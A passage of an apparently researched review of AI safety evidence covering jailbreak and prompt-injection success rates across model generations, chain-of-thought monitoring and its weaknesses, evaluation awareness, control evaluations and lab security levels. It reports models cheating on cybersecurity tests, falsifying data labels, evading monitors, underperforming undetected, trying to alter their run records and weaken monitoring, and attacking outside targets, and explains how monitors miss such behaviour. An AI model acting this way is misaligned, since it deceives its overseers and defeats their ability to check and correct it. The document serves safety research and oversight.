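A weak correlation across models is also weak evidence about change over time. Suppose one developer cuts its attack success rate from 4% to 2% with a new model, while another cuts its rate from 40% to 20%. Both have halved the rate, but on a chart of all four models, the gap between the developers hides the improvement. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also compared robustness with release date and found little or no correlation, which is more direct evidence of slow progress. But that comparison also mixed developers together, and it covers only models available by mid-2025.

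### The same prompts on two generations

Researchers can check whether a developer's models become safer by giving the same test to an older model and its successor. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), from the data company Appen, did this for four model families in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Twenty-six professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts that sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and half combined the same kind of request with an image. Annotators who didn't know which model had answered then gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers were.

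| Older model → newer model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. GPT and Claude were still the safest of the four families. The whole increase for GPT came from prompts with images, and GPT-5 resisted text-only attacks slightly better than GPT-4o did.

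These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would make the deterioration larger, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Different panels rated the two generations: 17 annotators for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. A harsher second panel could have inflated the newer models' rates, but that alone wouldn't explain why two families got worse and two got better.

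The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, which probably explains some of the increase. Developers have good reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that refuses readily also turns away people with harmless questions. But a model that answers more borderline requests has more chances to say something harmful, and the success rate counts any answer with harmful content, however minor. Most of the prompts also fall outside the areas, such as biological weapons, where developers have put their strongest safeguards.

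The study therefore shows only that a more capable model can do worse than its predecessor on a test already run on the predecessor, not that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more dangerous overall. A model's robustness can also differ from one test to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor here, but in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, only 1.0% of attempts to hijack it succeeded, one of the lowest rates.

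### Prompt injection from 2024 to 2026

Prompt injection has the longest series of results, although they come from different tests. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gathered the success rates developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly over that period, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

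Dziemian and colleagues give a cleaner comparison of two generations of Gemini. They reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models and added Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten the older one. But the researchers' sampling method limits those to at most 369. Even if all of them had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed against about 36% of the rest. Most of the improvement therefore seems real, at least against attacks from this period.

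The same rerun shows how much results on a fixed set of attacks depend on which models the attacks came from. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built mainly from attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look more robust than they are.

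Nguyen and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested 19 models as agents on 40 realistic software tasks, with injections hidden in files, settings and command output. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The success rate showed no steady trend across OpenAI's models. It was 16.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33.8% for GPT-4o mini, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4.

Some of these rates are misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it, so it may have escaped some attacks because it couldn't carry out the planted instructions. GPT-5, by contrast, finished the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs and often treated the attacker's instructions as part of the work. An AI judge decided whether these attacks had succeeded, but automatic checks for actual damage found that the rate fell only from 25.8% for GPT-5 to 19.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had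 the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as robustness.

Two tests from November 2026 include more recent models, with opposite results. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models with injections placed in compliance documents. The injections succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open-weight models, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. Four types of injection each succeeded 5% of the time or less on Claude Sonnet 5, so most of its failures must have come from the remaining types. The models also differ in size and developer, so age is only one possible reason for the gap.

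*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested OpenAI's newest models on tasks that affect the physical world. Injections succeeded 82% to 91% of the time, and no model refused any request, even openly harmful ones. GPT-6 Astra was the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort. Across all attack types, attacks on it succeeded 72% of the time at low effort and 94% at high effort. Judging from the percentages, each setting had only about 35 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the injection rates are high even so.

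| Published | Source | Models | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models | 27.1% of sessions |
| November 2025 | *International AI Safety Report 2025* | Major models released April 2024 to July 2025 | about half, within ten tries |
| March 2026 | Dziemian and colleagues, competition | 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| March 2026 | Dziemian and colleagues, rerun | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 45% → 16% |
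| October 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 | 26.3% → 12.6% |
| November 2026 | *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | GPT-4o; Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.8%; 10.7% |
| November 2026 | *When Coding Agents Get Arms* | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% to 91% |

Figures are comparable only within a row, so the table doesn't show a single downward trend. In the two rows that follow a developer from one model to the next, the attack success rate fell by a half to two thirds. This improvement is substantial, but the last row suggests that it doesn't carry over to new kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, similarly describes risk management techniques in general as "improving but insufficient".

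### When a safety score only measures capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) raised an objection that applies to every comparison of this kind. Across dozens of models, it found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. On such benchmarks, safeguards would appear to keep pace with capabilities almost by definition, and a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

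The objection applies much less to the attack tests described here, because their correlations with capability are only about 0.3. How well a model resists these attacks therefore depends on more than the ability that science tests measure.

It may still apply to simpler tests. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) criticise the common practice of reporting a single success rate from single-message prompts. Earlier analyses had linked that rate to capability. Conley and Chang tested closed models with both single messages and conversations in which the attacker keeps trying, and the two tests ranked the models differently. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, but it is easy to accept their point that a developer that reports only one of the two results can pick the more flattering one.

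A weak correlation could also result from two strong effects that partly cancel. A more capable model may be better at recognising attacks, but when it misses one, it is also better at doing what the attacker wants. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for GPT-6 Astra at high effort fit this explanation, although neither test was designed to separate the two effects.

### Does robustness follow the effort spent on defence?

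Capability explains little of the large differences in robustness between models. AISI attributes them mostly to the effort and money that developers put into defences, as Davies also did in his talk. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it. For example, an attacker might converse with it in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

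The competition results broadly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to running an experiment, because they changed the defences and kept the models the same. Adding explicit warnings about injection to the agent's instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of attacks chosen for being hard to resist, a bigger change than most model upgrades in the table brought.

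None of these studies measured what developers spent, and inferring a large effort from a good result would be circular. The amount of effort also can't be the only thing that matters. Classifiers designed to catch harmful chat messages only reduced the 58.2% to about 44%, because they weren't built for instructions buried in files. Meta's SecAlign was designed specifically to resist prompt injection, yet it was among the open-weight models, which generally did worse in the competition. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so developers with very different budgets seem to share some weaknesses.

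Capability may also help when the training is similar. Within Anthropic's 4.5 generation, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku (the smallest model), 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. Nguyen and colleagues found the larger model more robust in the Llama and Gemma families too, but less robust in the Qwen2.5 family.

The differences in robustness probably come mainly from how much effort developers put into defence, with capability a minor and unreliable cause. If so, safeguards won't necessarily keep up as models improve. Developers have to repeat the work for each new model and each new kind of task, and a new model can be less robust on images even as it becomes more robust on text, as happened between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.

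Some of that work doesn't depend on the model. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a very simple piece of agent software. When they took attacks that had succeeded there and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again. Part of the drop is chance, since many attacks also fail when repeated under the original conditions. But the software around a model also affects what an attacker can achieve. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the decisions that control them. A laboratory that uses agents for safety research sets their permissions and chooses what they read, so it can reduce this risk without waiting for a more robust model.

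## Laboratory measurements of monitoring: can overseers still see what models do?

A laboratory can limit what its research agents may do, but it still has to notice when an agent misbehaves within those limits. Its success depends partly on the quality of its monitor and partly on the agent's monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A developer can build a better monitor and still catch less misbehavior if its next model reveals less about what it is doing.

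### What a monitor reads

The developer gives the monitor a record of an agent's work and a description of what counts as misbehaviour, and the monitor returns a score or a severity grade. Above some threshold, the system blocks the action or alerts a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes three types of monitor by what they read besides the task itself:

- A chain-of-thought monitor reads only the agent's written reasoning.
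- An action-only monitor reads what the agent did with its tools, what came back and what it finally answered.
- A full-context monitor reads both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI uses this type on real traffic.

Actions alone are often enough to reveal crude harm, since deleting a database looks much the same whatever the agent was thinking. They reveal much less about subtle harm. If an agent botches a safety experiment, its actions may not show whether it made an honest mistake or failed on purpose. OpenAI gives deliberate underperformance in safety research as an example, and this is the case that matters most for AI-assisted safety research.

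In an earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI measured how much it helps a monitor to read a model's reasoning. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did moderately well. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better at every level of reasoning effort, and monitors that read everything did better still.

Developers now monitor much more of their agents' work. By June 2026 OpenAI was checking about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), but with a delay of about 30 minutes. That is soon enough to investigate an incident but often too late to prevent one. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, including in training, tests and public use. Inside the company, the system alerts people who can stop the work. Coverage had gaps before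 then. *Do AI models want to be monitored?* points out that chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach in July.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss misbehaviour or raise a false alarm about harmless work. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm reduces misses but increases false alarms. Because serious misbehaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true alarms.

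Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and seriously misbehave in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases flags nine a day. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless tasks, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

| False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
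|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

If a fraction *b* of tasks is bad, and the monitor catches a fraction *r* of the bad tasks and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are genuine is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, *f* must also be tiny for most alarms to be genuine.

People can check only a limited number of alarms. Anthropic's staff read roughly thirty summaries a week in its layered monitoring system, according to Help Net Security. At that pace, reviewing one day's alarms from the table's first row would take them almost eight months.

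Monitors in actual use raise serious flags on much less than 1% of tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents and simulated how GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have handled the final step. The monitor raised a serious flag for 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). It has one higher grade, for actions that seem to be part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI says that every alarm at this grade has been either false or triggered by an artificial test of the monitor.

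Nobody knows how many cases of misbehaviour the monitor missed in real work, because nobody has a complete list of what the agents did wrong. Researchers can count misses only in tests where they already know which runs contain misbehaviour.

### Why written reasoning is informative

In July 2025 about forty researchers, many of them from competing laboratories, signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that called reading models' reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. This opportunity depends on two conditions.

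Hard tasks require written reasoning, which a monitor can read. A typical language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. To work through a long series of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites research by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitors when a task can't be done without written reasoning.

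The other condition is that models can't easily control what they write. A model that could leave everything incriminating out of its written reasoning would be no easier to monitor than one that wrote nothing.

Even when both conditions hold, the chain of thought is not a complete record. In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Exame (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But using a hint takes little or no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing about it. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can also shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

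### Harder problems solved without writing

AISI has tracked the first condition by having models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. It measures difficulty by how long each problem would take a student who is good at competition mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes in December 2026, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models it had tested before.

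*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar conclusion using a different and broader set of tasks. It estimated a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, with anything from 8 minutes to an hour possible. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had earlier extrapolated from models released between 2019 and April 2026 and expected the time horizon to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

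An increase from 6 to 40 minutes is almost sevenfold. At one doubling every five months, METR's ordinary time horizon takes about 14 months to grow by as much. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different work, but models' ability to work without writing out their reasoning doesn't seem to be lagging behind their general capability.

Forty minutes is still far less than the working week of work that Astra can reportedly do when it reasons in writing, so it still needs to write out its reasoning for long projects. But a harmful step within a long project may be easy. Fudging one result or skipping an inconvenient check takes little thought, and a chain-of-thought monitor could already miss such things when the limit for work without written reasoning was 6 minutes. At 40 minutes, it could also miss more elaborate misbehaviour.

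AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Stronger models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones. Some models wrote hardly any reasoning at the step that broke the rules, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). That leaves a monitor little reasoning to check, whatever the model's motive. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone.

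The design of future models could weaken this condition further. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until models do all their reasoning where overseers cannot read it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides had signed the 2025 position paper.

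### Control over what models write

In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of the second condition, models' control over what they write in their reasoning, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain word. The controllability score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction, and a low score is good for safety.

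The first results were reassuring, with thirteen models from several developers scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* identifies DeepSeek R1 as the lowest scorer. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it, and in one small open model, reinforcement learning cut the score more than tenfold. Developers were making models reason longer and training them more, so the problem looked unlikely to grow quickly.

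The newest models don't fit that pattern. Financial Express reported the scores from OpenAI's system card for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March scores weren't restricted to this length, so 15.4% and 60.9% aren't strictly comparable. The scores of the three models in the table are comparable, and they rose almost tenfold from the first model to the second and nearly fourfold from the second to the third.

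Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and OpenAI doesn't know why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes in architecture aren't responsible. It found that control rose together with the model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning. If the two share a cause, both conditions that monitoring depends on could continue to weaken as training improves.

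The test is also limited because a model might be good at writing in lowercase on request but bad at hiding a plan, or the reverse. AISI ran a closer test of hiding by telling models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Both tests used explicit instructions, so their results show what models can do when told to. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

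OpenAI's direct tests of monitoring are consistent with these warning signs. Astra's chain of thought contained incriminating information less often than earlier models' did. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect that. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, so the decline isn't limited to one company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) concludes that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

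Jailbreak resistance has improved, though how much is disputed. Measurements of monitorability have worsened, so they cannot show that it kept pace with capabilities, whatever units are used. Developers have monitored far more of their agents' work over the same period, but each chain of thought they read is probably less useful for oversight.

### When the monitor resembles the model

Monitors don't always catch more violations when they can read a model's reasoning. In a simulated security test, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought, Exame reported. OpenAI didn't disclose in its documentation how many records AISI compared or explain why the monitor did worse with the chain of thought.

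Perhaps the reasoning gave the monitor a plausible excuse for something it would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A monitor with similar data and training may accept the same bad justification as the model it oversees, so that both fail on the same cases. Two monitors that each miss 20% of violations would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they always missed the same ones.

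The result doesn't establish which explanation is right, because the same monitor worked under both conditions. To find out, AISI would need to give the same records to a monitor from another developer. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

A developer can limit the damage by running two monitors, one that sees the model's reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigating whenever either raises an alarm. In AISI's test, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but the developer would also have had to investigate the false alarms from both monitors.

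Human reviewers may have a similar weakness. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI applied hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer, pieced together from companies' public statements. They point out that an agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why, and that reviewers tend to accept the explanation. As agents write more of a company's code and tests, the agents' blind spots can also end up in the tests meant to catch them, as Help Net Security explains. The researchers analysed how oversight could fail and did not measure how often it does, but both problems would apply to a laboratory whose agents write and check safety experiments.

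### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves as it would in real work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that assumption doubtful. Researchers usually measure it by looking for passages in the chain of thought where the model considers whether it is being tested.

In a November 2026 study, OpenAI looked for this in six models. Depending on the model, they voiced the suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions it analysed with Codex, its coding agent. The table also includes results from other tests, some by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

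| Setting | Models | Runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One OpenAI test | Six models | 57% to 83.7% | Exame |
| Real use of Codex | Six models | 4.6% to 23.5% | Exame |
| Simulated internal coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra | 2.8%; 9.6% | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5; GPT-6 Astra | 27.7%; 41.1% | OpenAI |
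| One AISI test before release | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 96% | 凤凰网 |

The models can evidently tell tests from real work to some extent, although they also suspect a test in a fair number of real sessions. This could distort test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it believes the work is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real ones, it will misbehave in 2% of test runs and 9% of real ones, so the test would understate the real rate of misbehavior by a factor of 4.5.

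Nobody has shown that models behave this way in general. The distortion can also go in the other direction, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be careless about consequences. AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated cybersecurity tasks and often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

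A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results, and the effect depends on the test. A low rate of deception or sabotage may only show that the model behaves well when observed. A low score on a dangerous ability could mean that the model held back. Jailbreak tests are probably less affected, because dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever the model believed when it wrote them, but a model that suspects red-teaming may refuse more readily. Even monitorability tests are affected, since OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

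In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in only 17 of 10,000. Apollo concluded that such low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra had so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine the model.

OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness in its simulation of internal coding tasks. When it excluded every case in which either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This correction is useful, but it removes only the cases in which a model writes its suspicion down. As models gain control over their reasoning, they may write down fewer suspicions even if they recognise tests just as often.

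More realistic tests avoid some of this difficulty. OpenAI's simulation started from real conversations. When another model was given a real run and one of Astra's simulated runs and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Voiced suspicion of being tested was also much less common in the simulation than in Apollo's staged scenarios.

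### Tests against a hostile model

Control evaluations avoid part of this problem by assuming that the model is hostile, so their results don't depend on how well it would behave on its own. A laboratory can use them to decide how much access to give an agent under the oversight the laboratory already has. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) similarly suggests using measurements of monitors to determine how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

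AISI's December 2026 results indicate that recent models are better than earlier ones at getting past monitors that read only their actions.

A good score in such a test is weak evidence that monitoring works if the simulated adversary was incapable or did not try hard. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of the runs, and counting those refusals as successes for the monitor would have made the monitor look far better than it was. A model might also hold back without refusing, which is harder to spot. Researchers therefore have to show that the adversary was at least as capable as the model they want to use, and repeat the test when they want to use a stronger one.

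### What monitors can still do

Reading a model's reasoning still helps in many settings. Exame mentions tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that could not be seen from the actions alone. AISI considers monitoring especially useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. Its monitors caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

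Evidence from real use is also less worrying than evidence from adversarial tests. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that any model had successfully falsified its reasoning, according to Ifeng (凤凰网). These findings are good news about how models behave now, but weaker evidence about what they could do, because successful falsification would be the hardest kind to find.

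OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. If it can't, it can evade monitoring of its reasoning mainly on tasks it can do without writing out its steps, and harder forms of sabotage should still leave traces. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique of the system card on the forum LessWrong, calls OpenAI's claim unjustified. The objection seems fair against a firm claim that Astra can't do this, since failed attempts to elicit a behaviour don't prove that a model is incapable of it, particularly if the model can underperform undetected.

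A better-behaved model might also need less monitoring. OpenAI presents Astra's alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and points out that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. But OpenAI identified those cases by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have caught Astra less than half as often as Sol. That seems unlikely, because Astra also improved in tests of its actions. In deliberately tricky workplace tasks, it caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for Sol. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, though it warned that Astra might act differently outside a simulation.

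Developers are looking for monitors that don't depend on what a model writes. One approach is to read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. *Rogue AI agents* calls this white-box monitoring, as opposed to black-box monitoring of text and actions. Anthropic's jailbreak probe already works this way, and OpenAI is studying similar methods for detecting misaligned behaviour. Detecting misaligned behaviour is probably harder, because a developer can generate as many harmful requests as it likes to train a jailbreak probe but has few real examples of sabotage. A model instructed to play a saboteur may not have the same activations as one that sabotages its work without being told to.

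Developers could also train models to remain easy to oversee. AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight* describes most methods for doing this as early-stage, but many of the experts AISI consulted thought that, with enough effort, these methods could become central to oversight as models become able to work with less written reasoning. The experts disagreed about whether the training would carry over to real use, since a model might learn to be open only when its openness seems likely to be graded.

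## Security practice: commitments, audits and outside ratings

A developer can't monitor a model if someone steals its weights and runs them elsewhere, or if an agent reaches a computer outside the monitored part of the network. Security practice is supposed to prevent both, and outsiders know less about it than about the other safeguards. Red-teamers can publish how long a jailbreak took, but a company that published exactly how it guards its weights would help thieves. Most of the public evidence therefore consists of what companies promised and how outside panels graded them.

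### What a laboratory has to protect

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because they give a thief the finished model without the cost of training it. They are also relatively easy to guard, since a company can keep them in a few data centres. However, *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this would probably become rarer.

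Research secrets are harder to protect. A later RAND report covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. These insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so no company can lock them all in one place. Someone who steals only the insights still has to pay to train a model, but can then choose its safeguards or leave them out.

Laboratories also have to keep their own agents within set limits. An agent that works on a company's code already has access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should tighten security around their internal models first, because these are probably the most dangerous and get little outside scrutiny. Some have no guardrails, and developers have deliberately trained others to be better at dangerous tasks or more inclined to misbehave.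 A laboratory that uses AI for safety research may need such models, since it can't test a monitor properly without a model that tries to evade it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale for the protection of model weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues.

| Level | Attacker the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
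| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state cyber agencies |

A company has to block every route that such an attacker could use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by Irregular, the company of one of the report's authors, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights. Nevo and colleagues estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A company with excellent encryption still falls short of SL4 if a criminal group can bribe an engineer who has the keys.

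Because the levels are defined by which attackers a company can stop, not by a fixed list of measures, a company can also drop a level without changing anything. If a criminal group can use an AI model to do work that once took a state agency, defences that stopped criminals in 2024 may not stop them in 2026. Growing capabilities also make the weights more attractive to steal.

No leading developer is known to have published its RAND level, and the speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate. The nearest thing to a public claim is Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That is roughly SL3, and it is the company's target rather than an externally audited result.

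Nobody seems close to demonstrating SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only a first revision, so specialists are still working out what the level requires. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government can steal model weights from American companies and is doing so. He gives no evidence of a particular theft, but it would be hard to rule one out from the public record.

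AI models probably need such protection now. Around the time of RAND's interim report in 2023, Nevo said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models could plausibly become significant for national security within two years. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its framework. A state would obviously want to steal a model like that, but the strongest public security target is still about SL3.

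### The first safety policies

Companies began to put their safety commitments in writing in 2023. The UK's technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and they did so on 27 October, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government also proposed "responsible capability scaling", in which a company would state in advance which risks it would watch for, whom it would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause until it had better protections. OpenAI (2025) dates the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to December 2023.

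In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In an earlier edition, METR listed what the policies had in common, including commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appeared before the right protections were ready.

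Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but checking whether it would halt is much harder because the company usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its protections are good enough.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of protections. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) covers models that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to put stronger safeguards against misuse and theft in place before releasing such a model.

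Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but couldn't rule it out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists this among the releases that triggered stronger protections under developers' own frameworks. Anthropic's policy therefore changed what the company did at least once, at some cost.

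Outsiders have tested how hard it is to jailbreak the models. Hundreds of people attacked Anthropic's classifiers in its bounty programmes, and AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their safeguards. These tests didn't measure how hard it would be to steal the model weights, and on that the public has little more than Anthropic's own account.

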